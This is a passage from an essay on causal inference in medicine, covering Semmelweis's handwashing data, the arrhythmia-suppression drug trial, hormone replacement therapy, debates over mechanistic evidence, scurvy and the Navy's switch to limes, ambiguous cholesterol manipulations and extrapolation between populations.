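The study still fell short of a controlled trial. Alternate admission assigned women to clinics, but nobody assigned handwashing to some women in the first clinic and not to others. Anything else that changed in that clinic in May 1847 could have contributed to the result. Semmelweis said nothing else had changed, and readers had to trust him. He also introduced the washing during a month with unusually many deaths, and such a month is likely to be followed by a better one whatever anyone does. The first clinic's death count was also incomplete, because when many patients were ill, the clinic sometimes moved them to the general hospital, which recorded their deaths as its own.

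The rise in deaths after Semmelweis left is harder to interpret. The first clinic's death rate reached 9.1 per cent in 1854, although the clinic still had a rule about chlorine. Semmelweis suspected that his successors let students ignore it. If he was right, the rise is further evidence that handwashing prevented deaths, but it is evidence against this if the students were washing properly. Lynøe and colleagues agree with Semmelweis and describe the washing after he left as half-hearted.

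### Why his colleagues refused the result

Ferdinand von Hebra, a supporter of Semmelweis, published the results for June to December 1847 in a Viennese medical journal, and the heads of other maternity clinics were invited to check them. Most of the responses were negative. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, thought the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient, and he attributed the fall in deaths to chance. Johann Klein, Semmelweis's superior, also attributed the fall to natural variation.

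Levy's second objection, unlike his first, was not about the mechanism, and it was more reasonable than it may now appear. Klein compared the 3.0 per cent who died from June to December with 5.6 per cent in the first five months of the year. According to Lynøe and colleagues, the second figure probably rests on an error in the records, which gave 912 births for February when the true number was almost certainly 312. The corrected figure is 7.8 per cent. If each woman's risk were independent of the others', a fall from 7.8 to 3.0 per cent in groups of this size would be far too large to attribute to chance. But the deaths came in clusters, as the case of the cancer patient shows, and in 1841 the monthly death rate had ranged from 0.7 to 22.6 per cent. In February 1847, without any chlorine, the corrected rate was only 1.9 per cent. Seven good months were therefore weaker evidence than that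 calculation suggests. The results for 1848 would have been a much better answer to Klein, but Semmelweis did not publish them until 1861.

Lynøe and colleagues believe that other doctors would have accepted Semmelweis's results if he had presented handwashing as a procedure that worked for unknown reasons. They blame the rejection mainly on his opponents' authority and on his half-developed theory, which invited attack. Nobody can test whether the other presentation would have succeeded, but the idea has some support because many doctors who rejected the theory adopted handwashing anyway.

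### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra beats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. By the 1980s there was a simple argument for treating them:

1. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely than others to die suddenly.
2. Sudden deaths after a heart attack often follow a disturbance of the heart's rhythm.
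3. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats.
4. Therefore, giving these drugs to survivors will prevent deaths.

The first three statements were true. In *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (James Lind Library, 2015), the cardiologist John Hampton recalls that the conclusion seemed obvious, so researchers ran small trials to see whether a drug suppressed irregular beats, without asking whether patients lived longer.

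The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was large enough to test the conclusion directly. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) states that they had recruited 2,309 patients by the end of March 1989. The patients had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms, and the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) adds that their heart attacks had occurred between six days and two years earlier. The investigators first checked whether encainide, flecainide or moricizine suppressed each patient's extra beats. One of the drugs did so in 1,727 patients, and only these patients entered the main part of the trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

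After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the corresponding placebos (3.0 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs were supposed to prevent fatal rhythm disturbances, but 33 patients taking them died of such a disturbance or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators continued to test moricizine in a second trial, described in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), but stopped that early too, after too many patients died in the first two weeks of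 treatment.

The third statement in the argument was correct, since the investigators had already confirmed that the drugs suppressed the extra beats of every patient they randomised. The mistake was to infer the fourth from the others. Extra beats may be only a sign of a damaged heart, as a barometer reading is a sign of low pressure, in which case suppressing them does nothing for the damage. Or they may contribute to sudden death, but the drugs also kill patients in some other way that outweighs the benefit. The trial was a good test of the effect of giving the drugs, which was what doctors needed to know. It was a poor test of the effect of the beats, and cannot distinguish these two explanations, because the drugs did not change only the beats.

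Evidence on beta blockers, another class of heart drug, also suggests that survival does not depend only on the number of extra beats. Hampton had lost interest in them because his team found that they did little to suppress irregular beats. But they improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for some other reason, as Maloney (1989) points out in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

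Doctors could conclude that these patients should stop taking encainide and flecainide without knowing how the drugs killed people. A few months after the announcement, Maloney wrote that the data did not clearly identify the cause of the extra deaths. Hampton thinks the drugs probably provoked dangerous new rhythms. Doctors already knew that this could happen in some patients, but they could not work out from the theory whether the harm would exceed the benefit.

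They also had earlier warnings. In 1980 Hampton's team began a trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, in 95 patients. It reduced serious rhythm irregularities, but 9 of the 48 patients on the drug died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a split at least this uneven would occur in under 2 per cent of such trials. The team dismissed the difference as chance, partly because they had not planned to compare deaths and partly because they saw no pattern in the causes of death. Several journals rejected the paper, and it did not appear until 1993. By the time the larger trial was announced in 1989, manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide.

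### Hormone replacement therapy

The case for the heart drugs lacked good evidence about deaths, but the case for hormone replacement therapy had both a plausible mechanism and studies of patients. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) describes a 1987 study that followed 2,656 women who took oestrogen and 3,437 who did not, for ten years or more. Those taking it had lower death rates from every cause except cancer. Oestrogen also seemed to improve the levels of fats in the blood, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting, all of which should protect the heart. Doctors prescribed the therapy widely, but in 2002 a large randomised trial found that women taking a combination of hormones had more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer than women on placebo.

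In the earlier studies, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Oestrogen is very unlikely to prevent homicide, which suggests that the groups were not comparable. Women who took hormones presumably differed in wealth, neighbourhood or way of life, and some of these differences may have protected their hearts as well. The mechanism did not expose this problem, and may have helped to hide it by making the correlation easier to believe. Some researchers now think that the therapy protects women who start it in their fifties, whereas many participants in the trial were over 60. Howick notes that others dispute this, and that even if it is true, the trial still gives good reason to think the therapy is harmful for older women.

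### The track record of mechanistic reasoning

Howick uses such cases to argue for caution about mechanistic reasoning, which means inferring that a treatment will work from what one believes about the mechanism. By one estimate he cites, heart-rhythm drugs killed more people each year than died in action in the entire Vietnam War. His other examples include bloodletting and the advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, adds grommets, the small tubes that surgeons put in children's eardrums to drain fluid. Researchers now think grommets do not help with glue ear.

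We cannot tell from a list of failures how often mechanistic reasoning fails, because the list leaves out the treatments that worked as expected. But Howick gives two reasons to think the failures are not just bad luck.

Mechanisms in the body are hard to identify completely. Anything a patient swallows passes through metabolism. Howick examined one chart of metabolism with 49 explanatory notes, some of which recorded that nobody yet knew the order of certain steps or exactly which molecules took part. A drug or its breakdown products may therefore set off mechanisms that no one has considered.

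It is also hard to predict how a known mechanism will respond to an intervention. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Sildenafil failed in trials as a treatment for high blood pressure but turned out to cause erections, and the manufacturer sold it as Viagra. When a treatment acts through both helpful and harmful pathways, predicting the overall result requires knowing their relative strengths, which a diagram of the pathways rarely shows. Wilde adds that a good story about a mechanism can be so convincing that people stop looking for evidence against it.

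Howick still sees value in mechanistic reasoning. A large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Studies had already shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and by simple mechanics a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Researchers nevertheless ran a trial to see whether the treatment improved breathing, and it did, but Howick questions whether the trial was needed. Unlike the similar-looking argument for the heart drugs, the goitre argument had evidence that shrinking the obstruction was enough to help and that the treatment did no serious harm by another route. Much of that evidence came from clinical studies, so the argument relied on a mechanism whose links experiments had already tested.

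### The Russo–Williamson thesis

Parkkinen and colleagues hold that a causal claim needs both a correlation and a mechanism behind it. This view goes back to the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who proposed in 2007 that medical researchers normally have to show both to establish a causal claim. Their thesis conflicts with the usual practice of evidence-based medicine, which ranks kinds of evidence, with randomised trials near the top and mechanistic reasoning at the bottom or left out.

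*Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* (Williamson 2019) explains what the thesis requires. A and B are suitably correlated if they remain statistically dependent after accounting for C, the factors that might plausibly influence both. A claim is established when people may properly treat it as evidence for further claims, which is a higher standard than having enough reason to act. The word "normally" allows for exceptions such as omissions, where no actual mechanism links the cause to the effect.

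The argument for the thesis is that a correlation can have many explanations besides causation. It may result from chance, bias or an unsuspected common cause, or researchers may have measured so many outcomes that some were bound to differ. Evidence about mechanisms can help to rule out these explanations. Williamson gives the example of the International Agency for Research on Cancer's review of mobile phones. Two large studies found that certain cancers were more common among the heaviest users, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak. The agency judged chance or bias to be the more likely explanation and did not regard the causal claim as established.

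Howick replies that doctors have often accepted treatments without knowing the mechanism, as they did with aspirin. Researchers still do not fully understand how general anaesthesia works. Surgeons use deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver pulses of current, to suppress tremors in Parkinson's disease, although how the stimulation works is also uncertain.

Williamson, like Parkkinen and colleagues, answers that the thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, and that good trials can provide this evidence themselves. Suppose enough trials agree, the effect is too large for bias to explain, and nothing else suggests that a mechanism is impossible. Once unusual cases are also ruled out, such as two variables that merely rise together over time, the only explanations left are that A causes B or that B causes A. Either way, some mechanism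 must connect them, and the order of events usually shows which is the cause.

This reply reconciles the thesis with the aspirin case but makes it much less demanding. Howick objects that it is circular to obtain evidence of a mechanism from a trial by assuming that every effect has one. The inference is not viciously circular, but the existence of a mechanism does not support the conclusion that the treatment works. The researcher reaches that conclusion by eliminating the other explanations and then infers that there must be a mechanism, so someone who skipped the last step would have just as much reason to prescribe aspirin.

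The condition that nothing else should suggest a mechanism is impossible does matter, as a trial by Leonard Leibovici shows. In 2000 he randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, and someone said a prayer for one of the groups. That group had had slightly shorter fevers (p = 0.04) and hospital stays (p = 0.01). Leibovici did not expect anyone to believe that the prayer had worked years before it was said. Williamson argues that everything we know about causes and effects counts against a mechanism, and that this outweighs the trial. Howick thinks the trial's own weaknesses are reason enough for doubt, since deaths did not differ significantly between the groups, it is unclear whether the outcomes that did differ had been chosen in advance, and the differences were small. Both explanations are reasonable, but a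 larger trial with one planned outcome would remove Howick's reasons for doubt and leave Williamson's. Even then, the doubt would rest on the general knowledge that causes do not come after their effects, which is much less than a theory of how a particular treatment works.

Mechanisms matter more when the clinical evidence is incomplete, as Williamson thinks it usually is. In 2002 the cancer agency had evidence that Chinese herbs containing aristolochic acid caused cancer, but not enough to conclude that the acid itself did. Some years later, with little new evidence from patients but strong evidence about the mechanism, it concluded that the acid was a cause. Williamson also describes a machine that adds oxygen to a newborn's blood outside the body while the lungs mature. Early observations suggested that it raised survival from about 20 to 80 per cent, and doctors knew in detail how it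 worked. Researchers nevertheless ran at least six randomised trials, in which babies in the comparison groups died. The heart-rhythm drugs had no such evidence of a large effect on survival itself. For the machine, that evidence did more than the quality of the theory to justify trusting the mechanism.

### Causes inside a black box

Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, distinguishes two attitudes among people who study the causes of disease. One is the mechanistic stance, that identifying the mechanism is both necessary and sufficient for inferring a cause. The other is the black box stance, that researchers should infer causes from well-analysed associations and need not worry about the mechanism. He doubts that any working epidemiologist holds either view without qualification, but he finds traces of both in their writing.

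Broadbent rejects the requirement to identify the mechanism, and Semmelweis is one of his main examples. Russo and Williamson had pointed out that doctors did not accept the link between contaminated hands and childbed fever until germ theory supplied a mechanism. Broadbent replies that this may be true as a description of what happened, but the doctors may have been wrong. If it is meant as a claim about what should have happened, it implies that if nobody had ever discovered germs, we would be right to dismiss the evidence for disinfecting hands, however much had accumulated. Semmelweis's own theory cannot be part of our reason for accepting his result either, because we no longer believe that theory.

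This is persuasive about handwashing in general, but less so about the doctors of 1847. They had seven months of results from one clinic, and the figures they compared those results with contained an error. More months of data and trials in other hospitals would have answered Klein without any theory of germs. In that respect the case supports Broadbent, since the evidence mostly lacked repetition.

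Broadbent also thinks that knowing a mechanism can leave researchers satisfied too soon. Doctors understood in detail the real mechanism by which stomach acid produces ulcers, but this did not lead them to the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes excess acid in many patients and which antibiotics can kill. Many doubted at first that bacteria could survive in the stomach. Yet he does not fully endorse the black box stance, because associations are often unreliable, as with hormone replacement therapy. He proposes that a causal claim implies that some mechanism exists, as Glennan holds, but that researchers can accept the claim without having discovered the mechanism.

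### Smoking and lung cancer

In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians reviewed the evidence that smokers were more likely to get lung cancer. It considered whether a common cause, such as an inherited tendency, might explain both smoking and cancer, and concluded that smoking itself was the best explanation. It suggested public education and limits on smoking in public places. Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, thinks the causal claim was established even though nobody had yet shown the mechanism by which smoke produced tumours. He is unconvinced by the reply that the College was only being cautious, because mistaken health advice wastes money and damages public trust.

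To accommodate this case, the philosopher Donald Gillies has proposed the weaker thesis that researchers must establish the correlation but need only show that a mechanism is plausible. By plausible he means supported by general background knowledge. By 1976 researchers knew that tobacco smoke contained many chemicals, that some of these probably reached the lungs and that certain chemicals could cause cancer, which made a mechanism plausible but did not establish one.

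Wilde sees a dilemma for defenders of the original thesis, who say that causal claims explain things because they imply that a mechanism exists. If so, anyone who establishes that smoking causes cancer has also established that a mechanism exists, which the weaker thesis denies. Defenders therefore seem to have to give up either their account of explanation or a convincing example. Wilde's possible solution is that researchers need only a plausible mechanism before they establish a cause, and that establishing the cause then establishes that a mechanism exists. He does not claim to have proved this. The solution makes the thesis consistent, but it requires only plausibility before researchers reach a conclusion.

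The two main cases in this section suggest that plausibility is an uncertain guide. Levy thought it implausible that a trace of matter on a doctor's hands could kill. In Britain, however, doctors already believed that childbed fever was contagious, and some were using chlorine before they heard of Semmelweis. The theory behind the heart drugs was plausible almost everywhere. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye (1990) found the results especially surprising because the patients had been at only moderate risk of dying from a rhythm disturbance. If plausibility had been the deciding test, many doctors would have had grounds to reject handwashing and to keep prescribing encainide.

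## Scurvy and cholesterol

A sound experiment can establish that a treatment works without showing which part of it is responsible. By 1800 the Royal Navy knew from experiments and long experience that lemon juice prevented scurvy. Many people credited the acid in the juice, so few saw any risk when the Navy changed from lemons to limes in about 1860. Polar explorers then got scurvy even though they drank their juice every day, and some doctors came to doubt that citrus fruit had ever prevented the disease.

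### Lind's six treatments

Scurvy results from a lack of vitamin C, which people have to get from food. The gums swell, the teeth loosen, dark spots appear on the legs and the patient eventually becomes too weak to stand. In the early 1740s it killed at least 380 of the 510 men on one of the ships that Commodore Anson took around the world.

James Lind's *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753) describes an experiment he began on HMS *Salisbury* on 20 May 1747. Lind, the ship's surgeon, had 30 or 40 men with scurvy to choose from, according to the James Lind Library. He picked twelve whose symptoms were as similar as possible, kept them in the same part of the ship and gave them the same basic diet. He divided them into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment for two weeks.

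| Daily treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon, for six days until the supply ran out | One man fit for duty after six days, the other well enough to nurse the rest |
| A quart of cider | Somewhat stronger, with slightly better gums |
| Elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid), 25 drops three times | Cleaner mouths but no other benefit |
| Vinegar, two spoonfuls three times | No marked change |
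| Half a pint of seawater | No marked change |
| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and resins, with a sour tamarind drink | No marked change |

Lind judged the last three treatments by comparing the men with other patients, who had taken little more than mild laxatives or something to soothe the chest. He did not assign the treatments at random, and two of the sickest men got the seawater. Each group also had only two men. If no treatment had any effect, the two men who recovered best would still have received the same treatment in 1 such experiment out of 11, and they would both have received oranges and lemons in 1 out of 66. The second figure is fairer, because sailors had been recommending citrus fruit for well over a century. Of four ships that left England for the East Indies in 1600, three lost 105 men to scurvy, while the crew of the fourth took lemon juice every day and stayed healthy.

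In a 2003 commentary for the James Lind Library, Ulrich Tröhler points out that Lind gave no reason for his choice of treatments. The experiment succeeded because one of them happened to contain vitamin C. Lind did not need a theory of how fruit cures scurvy to find out that it does.

His results also gave evidence about the active ingredient. The vinegar, the elixir of vitriol and the tamarind drink were all strongly acidic, and none of them cured anybody, so acidity in general could not explain the effect of the fruit. The experiment did not, however, rule out an acid found only in citrus fruit.

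### Why the Navy changed to limes

Fresh fruit does not keep on long voyages, so Lind recommended heating the juice in a basin over nearly boiling water for several hours, until it thickened into a syrup. He promised that a quart bottle would then hold "the acid, and virtues" of twelve dozen lemons or oranges. But heat destroys much of the vitamin C, and Tröhler finds it unsurprising that later observers saw no benefit from the syrup. Anyone who believed that the acid cured scurvy had no reason to expect this. The syrup's failure helped discredit the fruit itself, and for years the Navy preferred malt, which was cheaper and easier to store.

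The Navy adopted lemon juice in 1795, 42 years after Lind's book appeared. Harriette Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953) attributes this partly to the voyage of HMS *Suffolk*, which sailed from England to Madras in 23 weeks without scurvy while its crew received a daily ration of lemon juice. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780, but only two from 1806 to 1810. Lemon juice may not explain the whole decline, because the Navy also improved its food and made other health reforms in the same period (Harrison, *Scurvy on sea and land*).

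This success did not correct the belief about acid. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter announced in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* that he had cured scurvy with crystals of citric acid, which he considered as effective as the freshest fruit. He was surprised that the acid kept its power after a chemist had boiled the juice, combined its acid with a calcium compound and then separated the two again. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so either something else helped his patients or he misjudged their progress. Anderson reports in *On the Recent Differences of Opinion as to the Cause of Scurvy* that in 1847 a Dr Christison showed that milk could cure some cases, but wrongly attributed the effect to casein, a protein in milk.

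Around 1860 the Navy began buying limes from the West Indies instead of lemons from the Mediterranean. Maciej Cegłowski, on his blog Idle Words (2010), explains that the government preferred to buy from British plantations, and that people used "lemon" and "lime" almost interchangeably. The theory about acid also made the change look like an improvement, since limes are more acidic. The Navy then let the lime juice stand in open tanks and pumped it through copper pipes, and both air and copper help destroy vitamin C.

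Hardly anyone noticed the difference at first, because steamships had shortened most voyages and sailors seldom went without fresh food long enough to develop scurvy. The Navy's good health in the 1860s seemed to confirm that lime juice worked, although most crews would have stayed healthy without it.

### Scurvy in the Arctic and Antarctic

In 1875, George Nares led two ships carrying plenty of lime juice towards the North Pole. Within five weeks of setting out across the ice, half the men in his sledging party had scurvy. Some of the men who had stayed on board and never missed their daily dose also had it. An earlier Arctic expedition, on HMS *Investigator* in 1850, had stayed almost free of scurvy for two years. An official inquiry could not explain the difference. The *Investigator* had carried lemon juice, but nobody recognised its importance until Alice Henderson Smith went through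 the Admiralty's records some forty years later.

The Jackson–Harmsworth expedition to the Arctic in 1894 seemed to provide a better clue. One party ate fresh polar bear every day and stayed healthy. The ship's crew disliked bear and ate tinned and salted meat, which was often slightly off. They all developed scurvy and two died, although the expedition's doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, had watched each man swallow his lime juice. Koettlitz concluded that tainted meat caused scurvy and that the supposed benefit of citrus juice was "a delusion".

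This was a reasonable inference given what he knew. The healthy men had taken no lime juice and the sick men had taken it every day. Bacteriologists had also recently found the causes of several other diseases, so a poison produced by bacteria in old meat seemed a likely explanation. Supporters of this theory could explain why lemons had once worked by supposing that the acid killed the bacteria or broke down the poison. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (2011) describes one of the other theories, Almroth Wright's, that scurvy came from too much acid in the blood.

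But eating bear instead of tinned meat both removes the tinned meat from the diet and adds fresh meat, which contains enough vitamin C to prevent scurvy. On Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which began in 1901, the men got scurvy even though his doctors inspected every tin. Scott then made the same two changes by replacing the tinned meat with fresh seal, Koettlitz grew some cress, and the scurvy disappeared. Scott took this as further evidence against tinned meat. He therefore took seal on his long sledging journey in November 1902, but had it boiled repeatedly to make it lighter, which destroyed the vitamin C. All three men on the journey developed scurvy, and Ernest Shackleton nearly collapsed.

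Scott was right that replacing tinned food with fresh seal cured his crew. He was wrong to think the cure came from removing the tins rather than from eating the seal, but this mistake made no difference until he had to prepare the seal differently.

### How guinea pigs settled the matter

In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich reported that guinea pigs fed only on grain developed a fatal disease very like human scurvy, with loose teeth, bleeding and damaged bones. Fresh cabbage, carrots or fruit juice prevented it. Experimenters could now change one thing about a food at a time and measure how well it still prevented the disease.

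At the Lister Institute in London, Chick and her colleagues gave groups of guinea pigs graded doses of different foods to find the smallest amount that would protect them from scurvy. About 1.5 grams of raw cabbage a day was enough, which made it roughly as good as fresh lemon juice, gram for gram. They needed about 20 millilitres of carrot juice. Cabbage is hardly acidic, so acidity could not be what protected the animals. Acid does help to preserve vitamin C, however. Holst and Frølich found that fruit juices kept their power to protect better than most vegetables did, and correctly gave the juices' acidity as the reason.

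*The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), by Chick and her colleagues, reports the comparison the Navy needed in 1860. By volume, fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice. One monkey developed severe scurvy on 5 cubic centimetres of lime juice a day and recovered on the same amount of lemon juice. Preserved lime juice, the kind sailors drank, had no measurable effect. The BBC's *James Lind* puts the vitamin C content of limes at about half that of lemons, a smaller difference than in the animal tests. On either figure, fresh limes were a poor substitute, but most of the harm probably came from how the Navy stored the juice.

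These experiments also revealed some properties of the unknown substance. It passed through a fine membrane, so its molecules had to be fairly small. Heat destroyed it more gradually than one would expect of a protein. By the time chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932, the experimenters had learned which foods contained it and what would destroy it, without a theory of what it does in the body. They needed to identify the right variable, and they did so with more interventions.

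### Total cholesterol

Citrus juice contains an active ingredient that people had failed to identify. A different problem arises when a variable is made up of parts that have opposite effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate it with a simplified example about cholesterol, a fatty substance that the blood carries in several forms. They suppose that one form, LDL, causes heart disease, that another, HDL, prevents it, and that researchers who know of neither measure only the total. These are their invented figures:

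| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

If a diet sets someone's total cholesterol to medium, their risk becomes 0.1 if the diet produces high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 if it produces the reverse. Observing people who already have a medium total does not show which risk the diet would produce. In Spirtes and Scheines's imaginary population, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other. The risk among people with a medium total is then about 0.61, because nearly three quarters of them have the harmful combination. The risk across the whole population is about 0.48, so setting everyone's total to medium could make the population much healthier or much sicker, depending on which combination the diet produces.

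A simple equation, again with invented numbers, shows why experiments on such a variable may disagree. Suppose that

risk = 0.5 × LDL − 0.3 × HDL,

where risk is a score and the total is LDL + HDL. A diet that raises the total by 10 entirely through LDL adds 5 to the score. A diet that raises it by 10 entirely through HDL subtracts 3. If the diet raises LDL by 3.75 and HDL by 6.25, the two effects cancel and the score stays the same. The score can also change while the total does not: exchanging 5 units of HDL for 5 units of LDL adds 4. Someone who averaged one trial of each of the first two diets would conclude that raising cholesterol by 10 adds 1 to the score, which neither diet does.

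Changing total cholesterol is an ambiguous manipulation, like removing fat from a meal. Randomisation and blinding do not remove the ambiguity. A trial can measure the effect of one diet, but its results would not show that another diet that changes total cholesterol by the same amount might have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines therefore consider a single figure for "the effect of total cholesterol" misleading. They would rather report the range of possible effects, or say that the effect cannot be determined from the data.

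Cholesterol is more complicated than the example suggests. People with high HDL have less heart disease, and for many years doctors assumed that HDL protected them. But several drugs that raise HDL failed to prevent heart attacks in large trials, and patients who took one of them, torcetrapib, died more often than patients who did not. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so its trial does not prove that extra HDL is harmful. Together, the trials greatly weakened the assumption that raising HDL by any means will protect the heart. HDL may be more a sign of good health than a cause of it, or its benefit may depend on more than its amount. HDL may therefore be ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol, even though separating it from LDL removed one ambiguity.

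### How precise a causal question has to be

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argues that researchers should not ask for the effect of a variable until they can say how they would intervene on it. Obesity is one of his examples. People can lose weight by exercising, eating less or having surgery, and there is no reason to expect these methods to have the same effect on their health. In the notation that epidemiologists use, Y(a) is the outcome a person would have if the treatment A took the value a. To learn about Y(a) from data, researchers assume that anyone who has A = a has the outcome Y(a). If a person could reach the same weight in three ways with three different outcomes, Y(a) does not stand for a single outcome, so the assumption has no clear meaning.

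One remedy is to describe the trial that would answer the question, even if nobody could carry it out. Didelez (2025), in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrates this with the category "former smoker". No trial could assign people to be former smokers, because that would mean assigning them a past. The category also combines people who smoked for a few months with people who smoked for decades. It would be clearer to compare people who start smoking in adolescence and continue, people who start and then stop, and people who never start. No one can directly assign a level of air pollution or a body mass index either, but a city can change its traffic rules and a school can introduce an exercise programme.

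Didelez notes that researchers still disagree about whether an ill-defined question can have a valid causal answer, and that some think the demand for an imaginary trial restricts what epidemiologists may study. All causal claims are vague to some degree. Smokers differ in what they smoke and how deeply they inhale, but the Royal College of Physicians could still conclude that smoking causes lung cancer. Hernán himself asks only that no important vagueness remain.

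Spirtes and Scheines's second example shows that vagueness about total cholesterol does no harm when the outcome depends only on the total. They change the figures so that the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, whatever the proportions of HDL and LDL. Setting the total to medium now gives a risk of 0.3 however one does it. But whether a variable is too vague depends on the outcome, since the same manipulation may still have an ambiguous effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone.

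The term "citrus juice" was precise enough while the Navy bought only lemons. It became too vague in 1860, when the Navy switched to limes, and nobody at the time could have known this without testing the limes. An order for an ounce a day of juice from Mediterranean lemons would have protected the sailors without any theory of scurvy. But it would not have helped a ship that had run out of lemons and could get cabbage. Defining an intervention narrowly makes a claim about it safer but less general, and predicting which substitutes will work requires knowing which variable matters.

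### Where else a result will hold

When the Navy replaced lemons with limes, it also wrongly assumed that a result about one fruit would hold for another. Doctors make a similar assumption whenever they apply a trial's result to people unlike those who took part. Benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, worked well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients when doctors began prescribing it. Even within a trial, the average result may not apply to everyone. In a large European trial of surgery on the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, the operation appeared to increase deaths slightly overall, but it helped patients whose arteries were severely narrowed.

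Like Parkkinen and colleagues, many philosophers and doctors argue that a result carries over to a new group if the mechanism is similar there. If a trial excluded everyone over 60, a doctor might still expect the treatment to work for a 61-year-old, whose body has changed little since 60, but be less confident about a 90-year-old.

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls one difficulty with this argument the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism is the same in both groups, a researcher seems to need to know how it works in the second group. But someone who knew that would already know whether the treatment works there and would not need the original study. Steel proposes working out the full mechanism in the first group, then comparing only the stages where the two groups are likely to differ. Early differences matter only if they change what happens later, so comparing a few late stages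 may be enough.

Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer much more readily in rats than in mice. Rats, mice and humans all first convert the poison into the same product. Mice then make that product harmless very effectively, but rats and humans do not. Steel concludes that rats are the better guide to humans.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, deny that this avoids the circle. They point out that the comparison relied on studies of human metabolism and human cells, and argue that once researchers have studied humans, the rat studies are redundant. But the rat studies do not seem redundant, because neither kind of evidence was enough alone. As Howick and colleagues note, the human evidence on the second step came from blood samples and did not record who got cancer. The rat studies linked the poison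 to cancer, and the human samples gave a reason to think the link would hold in people too. This inference does assume that the later stages are alike in rats and humans, which may be false.

Howick and colleagues' other objections are stronger. Howick's earlier point that researchers often miss part of a mechanism applies here too, because a treatment may act by a route that bypasses the stages they compared. The results of experiments on mechanisms also have to be extrapolated themselves, usually from a laboratory. In laboratory tests, the herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of certain enzymes that break down steroids, so it should lower the levels of some steroid hormones in patients, but a clinical study found that it did not.

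A nutrition example shows that the relevant differences may not be biological. A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu provided food and health advice to mothers and young children, and severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. The food presumably nourishes children equally well in both places, but families in Bangladesh often used it in place of what mothers and children would otherwise have eaten. Men did the shopping, and in many households a mother-in-law decided who ate what. Cartwright argues from this case that planners need to understand why a programme works. Howick and colleagues reply that such understanding could also have misled the planners. For instance, it might have led them to give the food directly to mothers, and resentful relatives might then have mistreated the women.

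They accept that a well-understood mechanism can sometimes guide extrapolation. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery and may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and doctors can usually tell the two apart with a brain scan. The liver breaks down benoxaprofen, and doctors already knew that the liver works less well in frail old people, so they should have suspected that the drug would be dangerous for these patients. In both cases, one well-established fact about the mechanism was enough to identify the patients at risk.

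The scurvy experiments justified extrapolation in another way. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, so a rat fed on grain would not have developed scurvy, and tests on rats would have suggested that lemons and limes were equally unnecessary. Guinea pigs and humans don't make the vitamin, but Holst and Frølich could not have known this because nobody had yet identified it. They could see, however, that the animals' symptoms matched those of sailors, and that the foods that cured sailors also cured the guinea pigs. The same foods also failed in both species. Thousands of Austrian soldiers in Hungary had died of scurvy in the eighteenth century despite a large supply of dried herbs, and dried vegetables barely protected guinea pigs.

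## Damaging parts of songbird brains and of a microprocessor

Neuroscientists often try to find out what a part of the brain does by disabling it. They may destroy it, which is called lesioning, or silence it temporarily with a drug or light. If the animal can no longer do something, they conclude the part contributes to that behaviour. Experiments on songbirds and rats show that the two methods can give opposite answers about the same area. In another experiment, researchers disabled every transistor of a microprocessor in turn and learned very little about how the chip worked, even though their results were correct.

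### Silencing and destroying the same area

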